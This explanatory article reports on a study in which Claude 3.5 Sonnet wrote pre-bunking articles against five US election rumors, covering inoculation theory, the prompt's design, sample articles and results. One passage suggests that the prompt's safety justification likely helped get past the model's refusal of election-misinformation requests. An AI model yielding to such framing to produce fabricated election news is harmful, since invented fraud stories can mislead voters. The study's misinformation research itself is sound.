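# AI-written pre-bunking against election misinformation: the Washington University and Caltech study

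## What did the researchers report, and what is pre-bunking?

Pre-bunking means warning people about a false claim, and refuting it, before they meet the claim in persuasive form. In August 2024, three political scientists and a psychologist tested whether AI could write such warnings for an election. They gave American voters a short AI-written article warning them about a false election rumor, then a persuasive article promoting the same rumor, and asked how strongly they believed it. Voters who had read the AI-written warning believed the rumor about half a point less, on a scale from 0 to 10, than a comparison group who had not. Most of that difference had faded when the researchers surveyed the same people again, after what they report as one week.

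Mitchell Linegar, the lead author, worked on the subject as a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and has since moved to Washington University in St. Louis, where Betsy Sinclair chairs the political science department. R. Michael Alvarez, a political scientist at Caltech, co-directs the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project, and Sander van der Linden is a social psychologist at the University of Cambridge. Caltech reports that the John Randolph Haynes and Dora Haynes Foundation funded the research.

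The journal article came out in 2026, but its data describe voters in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. The first survey ran from August 7 to 14, 2024, and the follow-up from August 21 to 26. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) posted the results that October in *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, a preprint, which is a manuscript made public before a journal publishes it. They revised it in June 2025, and the journal Royal Society Open Science published the final version in August 2026. Caltech announced the findings on August 27 in *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026). Washington University followed on October 14, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, with Savat's *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (2026).

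The researchers made more modest claims in the published abstract than in the 2024 one. In 2024, they wrote that confidence in election integrity had increased. In the published abstract, which appears in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, they wrote that pre-bunking "modestly offset declines" in that confidence and that its effect on rumors was weaker a week later. The headline of the October announcement is much blunter than either abstract.

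### Inoculation theory

The psychologist William McGuire developed the method in the early 1960s. He thought that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them, which leaves people confident but easily swayed, much as a person raised in a germ-free environment has no resistance to disease. He expected a weak version of the opposing argument, presented with its refutation, to stimulate a person's defenses the way a weakened virus in a vaccine does.

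McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 University of Illinois students. He used health truisms that almost nobody disputed, such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal or to get a chest X-ray every year. For some of these beliefs, the students first read a message of about 600 words that raised two counterarguments and refuted them, and then read an attack of the same length. Agreement with the truisms averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale without any messages and 9.94 after the attack alone. When the students had first read a refutation of the same arguments used in the attack, agreement averaged 12.16.

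That is close to full protection, but when the attack used arguments that the refutation had not covered, agreement fell to 9.96, as if the students had read no refutation. In earlier experiments, with two days or a week between refutation and attack, McGuire had found some protection against new arguments as well. He guessed that people need time to think up support for a belief they have never had to defend.

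In the 1961 experiment, refuting the arguments after the attack also worked about as well as refuting them before it. McGuire doubted that all the findings would apply to controversial beliefs, because people who know a belief is under attack may respond differently to each kind of defense.

Election rumors are a very different topic from tooth-brushing. In slides from February 2025, also titled *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues report that the voters rated their belief in the rumor at nearly 5 out of 10, on average, before reading anything. Many of them had presumably heard it years earlier. For someone who already half believes a rumor, a pre-bunking article is partly a correction, so the analogy with vaccinating a healthy patient fits less well.

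Psychologists still use McGuire's scheme. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) divide an inoculation message into a forewarning and a refutation in advance. The forewarning tells readers that they may meet attempts to mislead them. According to *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, it is meant to motivate people to defend their position by making them see that it is vulnerable. Between the forewarning and the refutation, the AI-written election articles add a "weakened dose", a short, exaggerated version of the rumor that readers see just before the refutation.

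### Pre-bunking and debunking

Debunking is the more familiar practice of correcting a false claim after people have encountered it, as fact-checkers do. Van der Linden and colleagues report that corrections reduce false beliefs but usually leave people more misinformed than if they had never encountered the claim. Corrections also often fail to reach the people who need them, partly because those inclined to believe a claim avoid reading that it is wrong. Checking a false story also takes longer than producing one.

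The evidence is mixed on whether pre-bunking works better than debunking. The consensus statement cites a review in which pre-bunking had larger effects against conspiracy theories. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024) compared the two directly in an experiment with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Participants read a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19, with a pre-bunk beforehand, a debunk afterwards, or neither. Both reduced agreement with the false claim, and debunking did so slightly better. The comparison is imperfect because the pre-bunks dealt with common misleading strategies, while a debunk can address the specific claim someone has just read, but nothing in the experiment suggests that pre-bunking is more effective. The better argument for pre-bunking is practical, since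 it can reach voters early in a rumor's spread, before they have heard it, and a correction cannot.

Some pre-bunking messages refute one particular claim, while others teach people to recognize manipulation in general. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested the general kind, using short videos that explained scapegoating, quoting out of context, and attacking opponents personally. Google and its partners had made the videos for a campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the European elections of June 2024. Among 19,735 people aged 45 and over, those who watched a video became better at telling manipulative content from ordinary content than those who watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. The improvements were small, roughly 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations (a standard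 deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average).

Van der Linden co-wrote the election study, the consensus statement and the video study, so much of this evidence comes from people who helped develop the method.

### Why use AI?

Linegar, Sinclair and their co-authors chose to refute specific rumors. Their articles end with general advice, such as checking sources and distrusting emotional language, but most of the text deals with a single rumor. A refutation of this kind is useful only against that rumor or similar ones, so somebody has to write another when the next rumor appears. A video about a general tactic such as scapegoating can run unchanged through several elections.

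Pre-bunking articles are hard to write because they must state the false claim clearly enough for readers to recognize it later, but not so persuasively that readers believe it. People tend to find a statement truer the more often they have heard it, even when it contradicts what they know. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore advise communicators to repeat a falsehood only briefly, and only when correcting it. Linegar told Caltech that, traditionally, a human expert strikes this balance anew for each rumor.

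Experts cannot keep answering false allegations one at a time during a campaign, an approach Linegar and colleagues call "costly and slow." Sinclair says in Caltech's announcement that AI has made fiction cheap to produce, while verified information remains expensive. The team therefore used expert effort once, to refine a set of written instructions for a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, until it produced a satisfactory article about one rumor. They then reused the instructions for the other rumors.

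### The five rumors

The researchers picked five rumors that were already widespread in American politics:

- Voter fraud: people voted illegally, for instance as noncitizens, with mail ballots or by impersonating others, in numbers large enough to swing elections.
- Voter rolls: the official lists of registered voters were so inaccurate, or so easy to manipulate, that illegal votes by ineligible people may have counted.
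- Hacking: attackers broke into voting machines or counting systems and changed the results without anyone detecting it.
- "Blue shift": changes in the reported totals after election night, typically toward the Democrats, whose color is blue, showed that something had gone wrong with the count.
- Voting machines: certain equipment or methods of voting, including mail-in ballots and drop boxes, were insecure by their nature, or somebody used them deliberately to commit fraud.

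Unlike the rest, the blue shift is real, and the false claim is about its cause. In some places, mail ballots lean Democratic and in-person Election Day votes lean Republican, so the totals can move sharply as officials count different batches.

For each rumor, the team took an article from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, and shortened it to a two- or three-minute read. These "rumor articles" served as the attack in McGuire's theory. Four of the five articles concerned the 2020 election, although Caltech describes the rumors as myths about the 2024 election. The experiment therefore tested pre-bunking against old, familiar rumors, although it is intended for new ones.

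### How the experiment worked

The polling company YouGov recruited 4,293 registered voters from its panel of volunteers, chosen to resemble registered voters across the country. A computer randomly assigned each person to one of the five rumors, and then to one of two groups. The pre-bunked group of 2,165 people read the AI-written article about their rumor. The control group of 2,128 read an AI-written article about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read the rumor article and answered questions about what they believed.

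The study was a randomized experiment. If voters had chosen for themselves whether to read a pre-bunking article, those who read it might have trusted elections more to begin with, and the researchers couldn't have separated the article's effect from that difference. Random assignment spreads such differences about evenly across groups this large. The control group read the rumor article without a relevant warning, and the difference in belief between the two groups afterwards is the treatment effect.

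Participants read the pre-bunking article before the rumor article, as Savat and the researchers' slides report. Caltech's account wrongly puts the rumor article first, which would have made the experiment a test of debunking.

The study was also pre-registered: the authors publicly recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Researchers who look at enough outcomes will find something striking by chance, and a public plan lets readers check whether the authors set out to test a given result and whether they left out anything they had planned. One registered hypothesis was that pre-bunking against one rumor would also lower belief in the others, which is close to McGuire's question about new arguments. The authors left it out of the manuscript's discussion for lack of space. This is unfortunate, because protection that spread from one rumor to the next would reduce the need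 for a new article each time.

Even a well-run experiment gives only an estimate, because a different sample of voters would have produced a slightly different number. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. The interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. If an article lowered belief by 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.1, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.7, and an effect of zero would be hard to reconcile with the data. With a standard error of 0.3, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.1, and the same drop could easily be due to chance.

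## How does the AI write a pre-bunking article?

Linegar and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, to write every pre-bunking article in the experiment. They gave the model the Breitbart rumor article, a set of facts about elections, and a draft prompt (the written instructions for the task). The facts came from "Rumor vs. Reality", a page on the website of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The page is no longer on the site.

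People with experience writing pre-bunking articles then read the model's article. If they found fault with it, they changed the prompt and had the model write a new one, repeating this until an article satisfied them. They did this with a single rumor, voter fraud. The researchers then reused the final prompt for the other four rumors, putting in a new rumor and a new Breitbart article each time.

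Changing the prompt, rather than correcting the article itself, can improve later articles too. If an editor only cuts an overlong paragraph, the model may well make the same mistake in the next article, whereas a length limit in the prompt applies to every article from then on. Linegar told Caltech that this allowed the team to "front-load human effort and expertise", though that doesn't settle whether further human feedback on each new article would add anything.

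*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) also reports a second experiment, run in the days before the 2024 election, that used the same prompt structure with OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of Claude. The rumors in this experiment included allegations that noncitizens had registered to vote in Arizona and Nevada.

### Inside the final prompt

The final prompt has two main parts. The first, a "README" (programmers' term for an explanatory file), covers what the project is and why it is safe and useful. The second describes the task and has two blanks, which a program filled with a one-sentence statement of the rumor and the full text of the rumor article.

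The researchers also told the model to match the style and organization of a finished example. This was presumably the voter-fraud article, because the other four open with the same two sentences. If so, the reviewers' work shaped the later articles through both the rules they wrote and the example.

Every article was to have three components:

- Forewarning: a brief introduction alerting readers that misinformation about elections exists.
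- Weakened dose: a short, invented paragraph in the style of a news report, which imitates common false claims but is clearly exaggerated or false.
- Refutation (the prompt's own term is "prebunk"): an explanation of why the claims are false and what tactics they use, with accurate information about elections.

Most of the remaining rules concern the weakened dose, which should be two or three sentences long and followed immediately by the refutation. It should use emotional language and exaggerated claims, as real misinformation does, but replace names, places and exact numbers with general wording. The stated reason is that this makes the article useful against more rumors. For example, a warning about one county's ballots might do little against a rumor about the next county, while a warning about "a state" could help with either.

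In the refutation, the model was to write plainly and show how small any real discrepancy is compared with the total number of votes. It was to point out manipulation tactics, such as appeals to emotion, complex-sounding analyses, and grainy videos offered as evidence. It was also to emphasize that voter fraud is rare and elections have many safeguards, and to encourage readers to check what they read.

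The instruction to emphasize safeguards is reasonable for these five rumors, but it would apply to any rumor someone put in the blank. The prompt doesn't tell the model to check whether a rumor is false, so someone has to establish the facts first. If county officials really had misplaced a box of ballots, the same prompt would probably still produce a reassuring article.

### The voter-rolls article

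The voter-rolls article shows how the components fit together. It started from a Breitbart report about New Jersey, based on research by the Public Interest Legal Foundation, a group that was suing the state's chief election official. The group had found 2,398 people on the state's rolls whose recorded birth dates would make them 105 or older, 8,239 duplicate registrations, and more than 33,500 registrations with placeholder or fictitious birth dates.

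All five articles open with the same two-sentence forewarning. Readers learn that politically motivated people often spread false information to manipulate opinion about elections, and that they may encounter such claims during an election season or after a close race. The forewarning doesn't mention voter rolls or either party.

The AI then writes the weakened dose of misinformation in three sentences. The reader "might come across" a shocking news article claiming that more than 10,000 registered voters in "Midwest State" are at least 150 years old, with some birth dates going back to the Civil War. According to this imaginary article, officials are hiding this to cover up massive fraud, and millions of votes from dead or fictitious people have swung recent elections.

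The model changed nearly every detail of the original. It turned New Jersey into "Midwest State", raised the age from 105 to 150, and roughly quadrupled the number of voters. It also made the accusations much more extreme. The Breitbart report doesn't claim that there were millions of fraudulent votes, and the closest it comes to alleging a cover-up is the lawsuit, in which the foundation accuses the state of withholding documents about how it removes duplicates.

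The article calls these claims entirely false and gives three replies. The first is that many registration systems enter a placeholder, such as January 1, 1900, when a voter's exact birth date is unknown. A voter listed as 124 years old may therefore be an ordinary person whose birth date is missing from the file.

The second reply puts the numbers in proportion. Suppose a state has 5 million registered voters, and 2,000 of the registrations have unusually old birth dates:

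2,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.0004 = 0.04%

That is one registration in 2,500, which the article describes as far too few to significantly affect an election. The third reply is that officials regularly maintain the rolls by removing voters who have died, updating addresses and resolving duplicates, and they take care not to remove eligible voters by accident.

The arithmetic is correct, but this is the weakest of the three replies. The figures are hypothetical, and the model used 2,000, which is close to New Jersey's real number, instead of the 10,000 in its own weakened dose. Using 10,000 would give 0.2%, and using the 33,500 placeholder or fictitious dates in the Breitbart report would give 0.67%. These percentages are still small, but margins of this size can decide elections. Joe Biden won Arizona in 2020 by about 10,500 votes out of 3.4 million, or 0.3%.

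The point about placeholders is much stronger because it removes the reason for suspicion. A strange birth date on a registration is not an illegal vote, however many registrations have one. A reader who remembers only that will have a good answer to the New Jersey report, but the 0.04% figure alone may leave them wondering about the next close race.

The article ends by advising readers to ask whether a report compares its numbers with the total, whether it quotes election officials or nonpartisan experts, and who benefits from doubt about elections. It also advises them to be wary of phrases such as "massive fraud" and "deliberate cover-up". Both phrases echo the weakened dose of misinformation, so readers can immediately try the advice on the text they have just read.

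### The other articles

All five articles follow this pattern, with different claims and replies:

| Rumor | Claim in the rumor article | Claim in the weakened dose | A main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter fraud | Witnesses at an Arizona hearing allege more illegal ballots than Biden's margin of victory | An audit in Arizona finds 74,243 mail ballots with no clear record of anyone sending them out | The auditors' own hand count confirmed Biden's win in the county |
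| Voter rolls | New Jersey's rolls contain 2,398 people aged 105 or older | A state's rolls contain over 10,000 people aged 150 or older | Many systems use placeholder birth dates |
| Hacking | Hackers could alter the bar codes that some voting machines print | A whistleblower saw foreign hackers change thousands of votes | Large-scale tampering would show up in audits |
| Blue shift | Reported batches of votes solely for Biden are not credible | Over 500,000 votes for one candidate arrive at 3 AM | Mail ballots lean Democratic in some areas |
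| Voting machines | A software "glitch" gave Biden thousands of votes in a Michigan county | An insider reveals that software secretly flips votes in swing states | Georgia's hand recount of 5 million ballots confirmed the result |

The model did not follow its instructions very strictly. Only the voter-rolls dose keeps to three sentences, and the others have four to six. The longest is in the voter-fraud article, the one the reviewers had worked on. That dose breaks the rule about general wording by naming Maricopa County, the company Cyber Ninjas and its chief executive, and by giving an exact number of ballots.

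That dose is based on a real case. Cyber Ninjas reviewed the county's ballots for Republicans in the Arizona Senate. Perhaps the article's reviewers thought the case was notorious enough to name. Naming it makes the refutation more specific, since readers learn that the company's own recount gave Biden 99 more votes and Donald Trump 261 fewer. However, the article misplaces a decimal point when it converts those changes to a percentage.

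The researchers also used the model to write the control group's article, giving it one of the pre-bunking articles and asking for a similar piece about remote work and city planning. The article begins with exaggerated headlines about deserted downtowns, corrects them point by point, and closes with advice to look for reputable data and distrust sensational stories. Because both groups read some general advice about sensational claims, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the warning about election misinformation and the refutation of the rumor, which the control article lacked.

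### A claim that is clear but not convincing

Stating a rumor clearly without making it persuasive was difficult for the model too. Linegar told Caltech that the team needed many rounds of revision before the model would condense and weaken a claim without repeating it verbatim. Because the model works from the text of the rumor article, it might copy from it, and a pre-bunking article that repeated Breitbart's most persuasive sentences would help convince readers of the rumor.

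A dose can also be too weak. Linegar and colleagues note that it must resemble the false information people will meet later. In the experiment, the model had a considerable advantage because it worked from the same article that the voters would read next. During a campaign, an official would have at best an early version of a rumor that was still changing.

Even with that advantage, the weakened dose sometimes bears little resemblance to the rumor article. Breitbart's article on hacking is fairly sober, citing an Associated Press report and a federal judge's order and including the manufacturers' denials. In the weakened dose, foreign hackers change votes "with the click of a button", and the story comes with grainy video clips and meaningless diagrams. Breitbart's article has no such clips or diagrams, and the model probably took them from the list of tactics in the prompt. So readers learned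 to distrust anonymous sources and sensational language, and then read an article with named sources and a measured tone.

The refutation in the hacking article is more useful than the imitation of fake news. It explains that large-scale manipulation would leave discrepancies in post-election audits, which directly addresses the worry about bar codes. If the article protected readers, these facts may have helped more than the imitation did.

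### Is it safe to write fake news for this purpose?

In most of these articles, the weakened dose is false news that an AI invented at the researchers' request. In the README, the researchers defend this by saying that the claims are recognizably false or exaggerated, and that each is immediately followed by a full refutation based on accurate information from reliable sources. They add that the articles avoid targeting particular people or groups, state openly that the examples are fabricated, and teach readers to recognize tactics.

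This case probably also made the model less likely to refuse. AI companies train their models to refuse requests for election misinformation, and the model might have rejected a request for a false story about voter fraud that came without an explanation of the project.

The immediate refutation is the best of these safeguards, and every article has one, so anyone who reads the whole page will see that the claims are wrong. Someone who sees only a screenshot of the middle paragraph could easily miss this, especially with the blue-shift dose, which has its own headline and reads like a breaking-news post. Survey participants were unlikely to see the dose on its own, but social media users might.

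The examples are not labeled as clearly as promised. None of the five articles contains a statement that its example is fabricated. Each introduces the example as something the reader might come across, then calls it false, baseless or misleading. A reader of the voter-rolls article could reasonably conclude that a news site had published a story about 10,000 voters aged 150. This misunderstanding is minor, since the reader still learns that the story is untrue, and one extra sentence would prevent it.

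Inventing a claim that everyone will recognize as false is also harder than it looks. In their second experiment, Linegar and colleagues included a full-strength rumor that a state's database listed numerous voters over 150 years old, often accompanied by accusations of an official cover-up. This rumor is almost identical to the weakened dose from the first experiment. Some people may already believe an exaggeration that seems absurd to an expert, so the protection has to come mainly from the refutation.

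### The public demonstration

The team has put a version of the article writer online at electionbot.chat. WashU describes it as an interactive demonstration that automatically drafts pre-bunking articles from trusted facts. Users don't need to know how to write a pre-bunking article because the researchers put that knowledge into the prompt. When Linegar and colleagues presented the project in February 2025, the same site offered a chatbot.

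To repeat the researchers' method, a county election official would give the tool a short statement of the rumor, an article or post promoting it, and reliable facts that answer it. The tool would then return a draft article. Finding the facts will probably take the most time. CISA's page covered common rumors that had circulated for years, but a new rumor about a particular polling place would require details that only local officials have.

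The team hopes those officials will use the tool, along with government partners and other trusted communicators. Sinclair told Caltech that election officials across the country are answering many calls and emails about rumors. An official who has worked out how to answer one of those calls already has most of what they need to use the tool.

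## How much did the articles change belief in the rumors?

Reading a Breitbart article made voters somewhat more inclined to believe the rumor it promoted, and reading a pre-bunking article first prevented nearly all of that increase. Linegar and colleagues measured "rumor confidence", or how strongly voters agreed on a scale from 0 to 10 that the rumor was true, at the start of the survey and again after the reading. The average rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 in the pre-bunked group.

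The researchers gave their detailed figures in slides and in the June 2025 revision of the preprint. The published version seems to report the same main result, since Savat's description of it gives the same 0.43-point rise in the control group and a slight fall in the pre-bunked group.

### What the voters did

In the August 2024 survey, each voter read either a pre-bunking article or the one about remote work, and then the Breitbart article about their assigned rumor. Most of the pre-bunking articles are 300 or 400 words long, somewhat shorter than the Breitbart articles.

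The experiment had two groups for each of the five rumors, making ten groups of 403 to 458 people. The pre-bunked and control voters were similar in age, education and party, as expected with random assignment. YouGov weighted the answers, counting some people more heavily than others so that the sample matched registered voters in characteristics such as age, race, education and past votes. More than half of the participants said they followed politics most of the time.

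### An effect of half a point

The simplest estimate of the treatment effect compares how much each group changed:

Control group: 5.32 − 4.89 = +0.43

Pre-bunked group: 4.78 − 4.85 = −0.07

Difference: −0.07 − 0.43 = −0.50

The researchers' main estimate is slightly larger, at −0.551, with a standard error of 0.066 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.68 to −0.42, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. It comes from a regression, which in effect compares pre-bunked and control voters who started with the same rumor confidence and had similar backgrounds. Random assignment already makes the comparison fair, but this adjustment makes the estimate more precise by removing some of the variation in people's answers that is unrelated to the articles.

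The preprint could easily lead readers to overestimate the effect. The researchers label the figures of 0.09 beside the averages as standard deviations, and they describe the control group's rise as around four standard deviations. That would be an astonishing result for a three-minute article. But a standard deviation of 0.09 would mean that almost every voter gave a number very close to 5, when Democrats started at an average of about 2.6 and Republicans at about 7.3.

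The 0.09 is almost certainly a standard error. Multiplying it by the square root of the control group's size (√2,128 ≈ 46) gives a standard deviation of about 4 points, which is plausible for a question on which people disagree this much. The control group's rise was therefore about a tenth of a standard deviation.

In their slides, Linegar and colleagues report a treatment effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Dividing the half-point effect by a standard deviation of 4 gives only about 0.13, so they presumably used a narrower measure of spread, perhaps one based on how much people's answers changed. The effect is small by either measure, and is about a ninth of the existing gap between Democrats and Republicans.

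Voters who rated the rumor above 5 leaned toward believing it. Before the reading, they made up 44.2% of the control group and 44.6% of the pre-bunked group. Afterwards, they made up 48.8% of the control group and 43.3% of the pre-bunked group, a gap of 5.5 percentage points, or about one voter in 18. More than two in five pre-bunked voters still leaned toward believing the rumor minutes after reading that it was false.

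### Prevention more than correction

Of the half-point difference, 0.43 points came from the control group's rise and only 0.07 from the pre-bunked group's fall. On average, the articles mostly stopped Breitbart from persuading people and did little to change what they already believed, as inoculation theory predicts. Someone who reads a pre-bunking article but never comes across a persuasive version of the rumor may therefore gain very little from it.

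Savat reports that the Breitbart articles were meant to be a strong test. They are more realistic than anything the researchers could have invented, because Breitbart had published them for its own readers. But they weren't very persuasive. McGuire's attacks on health truisms lowered agreement by 2.5 points on a 15-point scale, or about a sixth of the scale, while the Breitbart articles raised confidence in the rumors by less than a twentieth of its scale. The experiment can't show how well the pre-bunking articles would hold up against a stronger attack, such as weeks of repetition by a politician the voter trusts.

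### Results by party

The effect held across party lines, as Caltech reports. Linegar and colleagues' slides give these averages:

| Voters | Control group | Pre-bunked group | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.60 → 3.30 (+0.70) | 2.67 → 2.82 (+0.15) | −0.55 |
| Independents | 4.76 → 5.09 (+0.33) | 4.52 → 4.44 (−0.08) | −0.41 |
| Republicans | 7.26 → 7.51 (+0.25) | 7.28 → 6.99 (−0.29) | −0.54 |

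Breitbart has a right-wing readership, but its articles changed Democrats' beliefs the most. Democrats had more room to go up, since a Republican who starts at 9 or 10 can hardly go higher. Many Democrats may also have been seeing these arguments for the first time.

Among Republicans, slightly over half of the difference between the pre-bunked and control groups came from a fall in belief in the pre-bunked group, so the articles corrected some existing belief as well as preventing persuasion. This is encouraging because Republicans had the most belief to correct. But after the reading, 73.5% of pre-bunked Republicans still leaned toward believing the rumor, compared with 81.6% in the control group.

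The researchers registered a prediction that people who initially believed more rumors would benefit less, but they don't discuss it in the manuscript. The party averages give it little support, since Republicans were initially by far the most confident in the rumors and benefited about as much as Democrats. This evidence is indirect, because party is only a rough indicator of how many rumors a person believes.

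The smaller difference among independents probably doesn't mean much. Their two groups happened to start 0.24 points apart, and each had only about 650 people. The researchers had planned to test whether the effect varied with partisanship, but they had not specifically registered these separate analyses by party.

### Was there a backlash?

A correction could backfire. A voter who distrusts election officials might take a denial as proof that the officials are hiding something, and then believe the rumor more firmly or trust elections less. The researchers expected any backlash mainly among Republicans, who believed the rumors most.

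Republicans' confidence in the rumors fell, and the published abstract reports "no evidence of partisan backlash". Confidence in the national vote count didn't fall relative to the control group. The researchers point out that backlash has also been much rarer in other recent experiments than earlier work suggested.

Average belief in a rumor can fall even while some individuals become more convinced, so it helps to look at each party group separately. In thirteen of the fifteen combinations of three party groups and five rumors, the share of voters leaning toward the rumor fell more or rose less in the pre-bunked group than in the control group. One of the two exceptions is negligible. The other is the blue shift rumor among Democrats, where the share leaning toward the rumor rose from 22.9% to 27.4% in the pre-bunked group and fell from 30.7% to 27.0% in the control group.

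This is probably chance. The two groups each had fewer than 200 people and were almost 8 percentage points apart before reading anything. A real backlash would also be more likely among people who already believed the rumor than among Democrats, most of whom did not.

### Results by rumor

The articles did not work equally well against every rumor. This table shows the share of voters who leaned toward believing each one, before and after the reading:

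| Rumor | Control group | Pre-bunked group | Difference between the changes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter fraud | 47.8% → 52.0% | 43.9% → 42.9% | −5.2 |
| Voter rolls | 42.1% → 52.2% | 44.2% → 45.4% | −8.9 |
| Hacking | 40.6% → 46.6% | 45.4% → 40.0% | −11.4 |
| Blue shift | 46.9% → 48.0% | 44.3% → 46.1% | +0.7 |
| Voting machines | 43.7% → 45.1% | 45.2% → 41.5% | −5.1 |

Breitbart's report on New Jersey's voter rolls was the most persuasive. In the control group, average confidence in the rumor rose from 4.78 to 5.79. Even among Democrats, the share leaning toward the rumor rose from 19.6% to 31.0%. The report is full of exact numbers, and few readers would know whether they are alarming or routine. In the pre-bunked group, which had just read about placeholder birth dates, average confidence barely moved, from 4.68 to 4.73.

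After reading the blue-shift article, the control group's average belief in the rumor fell from 5.21 to 5.07. The article gave readers little reason to believe the rumor. It reports a radio interview with Hans von Spakovsky of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who found the reported batches of Biden votes suspicious but conceded, "I don't have evidence of misconduct." The pre-bunking article made no visible difference, and the researchers argue that there was no increase in belief for it to prevent.

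That explanation is fair but incomplete. The voting-machines rumor article hardly persuaded the control group either, judging by the share above 5, but the share of believers in the pre-bunked group still fell by 3.7 points. So a pre-bunking article can apparently lower belief in a rumor even when the rumor article is weak. The blue-shift pre-bunking article did not, although more than four in ten of its readers leaned toward the rumor beforehand.

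The hacking rumor shows the largest difference in the table, which is surprising because its weakened dose looked so little like the Breitbart article that followed. This fits the suspicion that the facts in the refutation matter more than the imitation of fake news. The hacking and voter-rolls articles each offer three factual replies and the other three articles offer two, but with only five articles this could easily be a coincidence.

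These comparisons are much less certain than the overall result. Each rumor's estimate uses only a fifth of the sample, so its standard error is roughly twice as large (√5 ≈ 2.2), and a comparison between two rumors combines the uncertainty of both. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in the treatment effect between rumors, and the order of the rumors might well change in a larger experiment.

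### How false were the rumor articles?

Much of what Breitbart reported in the five articles was accurate, though the researchers call all five misinformation. The clearest case is the hacking article, which draws on the Associated Press report on machines whose bar codes voters cannot read and on the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's reporting about Georgia's new system. It also quotes US District Judge Amy Totenberg, who wrote that the risks were "neither hypothetical nor remote under the current circumstances."

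Breitbart does not allege in the article that anyone hacked an election, which is the rumor's false claim. A voter could believe every sentence in the article and still reject the rumor. When confidence in the rumor rose in the control group, voters were drawing a false conclusion from mostly accurate reporting.

This is a common way to mislead people, so it is reasonable to test a defense against it, but it makes a drop in confidence in the rumor harder to interpret. A pre-bunked voter who rejected the claim that hackers had changed an election was right to do so. If the same voter also stopped worrying about unreadable bar codes, the article had led them to drop a legitimate concern. Caltech reports that the researchers also measured confidence in true election facts, which can show whether a warning makes people more accurate or only more trusting of elections.

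The voter-rolls rumor raises a different problem, because it combines a claim about inaccurate rolls with one about illegal votes. If participants rated the whole statement, some may have agreed because they had just learned from the report that New Jersey's rolls contained thousands of duplicates and impossible birth dates. Part of the full-point rise in the control group may therefore reflect learning about real errors rather than a stronger belief in illegal votes.

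The other articles vary too. In Antrim County, Michigan, the first reported results did wrongly show Biden ahead, and Breitbart noted that officials had corrected them. The voter-fraud article is much worse. A witness at the Arizona hearing estimates that between 120,000 and 306,000 "fake people" voted in the state, based partly on the number of voters having grown faster than the population. Breitbart relayed the estimate without rebuttal. Pre-bunking that kind of claim is easier to justify than pre-bunking a judge's warning about security.

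### Comparisons the experiment could not make

Everyone in the experiment read a rumor article minutes after the first article, so the experiment measures the effect of pre-bunking only when a rumor follows almost immediately. The researchers compared people who read both the pre-bunking article and the rumor article with people who read the rumor article but no pre-bunking article. A fuller design would have added a group that read only the pre-bunking article and a group that read neither.

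A group that read only the pre-bunking article would have shown how it affects voters who never see the full rumor, who could be most of the audience in a real campaign. The refutation might lower their belief slightly, but some people who had never heard the rumor might remember the weakened version in the article and forget the refutation.

The researchers attribute the control group's 0.43-point rise in belief to the Breitbart articles. They are very likely right, since the rise happened within a few minutes, but people sometimes change their answers simply because they answer the same question twice. A group that read neither article would have helped to separate the two explanations. Random assignment protects the half-point difference between the groups from this problem, but it doesn't protect the rise within the control group. The claim that pre-bunking mainly prevents persuasion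 depends partly on that rise.

The timing of the questions may also have made the pre-bunking articles look more effective than they were. Voters who had just read that a claim was "entirely false" could guess which answer the researchers hoped for, and some may have given it without changing their minds. The effect was much smaller in the follow-up survey, which is a better guide to what people came to believe.

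The control article also warns against sensational claims, so it may have made the control group a little more skeptical of Breitbart too. If so, the experiment slightly understates the benefit of pre-bunking compared with no article at all. Any such skepticism was weak, however, and evidently not enough to protect people, because the control group's confidence in the rumors rose anyway.

The most useful group the study lacked is one that read the same AI-written refutation after the Breitbart article. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes an experiment that compared the two orders, with 620 American adults in its final sample. Some read a warning before a misleading article, some read a debunking after it, and some read both. The warning made people trust AI-generated information less in general, but it worked less well than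 the debunking. It did not significantly reduce the misleading article's influence on their reasoning, according to the preprint of the same work, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation*.

That warning was about the source of the information, while Linegar and colleagues' articles refute a specific claim, so they had a better chance of working. But neither McGuire's 1961 experiment nor the European one by Bruns and colleagues showed an advantage for refuting a claim in advance. The AI-written articles might have worked just as well if people had read them after hearing the rumor. If so, an election office that learned of a rumor too late to warn voters could still publish the same article.

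## What was left a week later, and did trust in elections rise?

By the follow-up survey, about 30% of the articles' effect on rumor confidence remained, and their effect on trust in elections had disappeared. Of the original 4,293 voters, 3,520 (82%) answered again between August 21 and 26, 7 to 19 days after the first survey. The researchers' "one week" is the shortest possible gap, and the typical gap was probably closer to two weeks.

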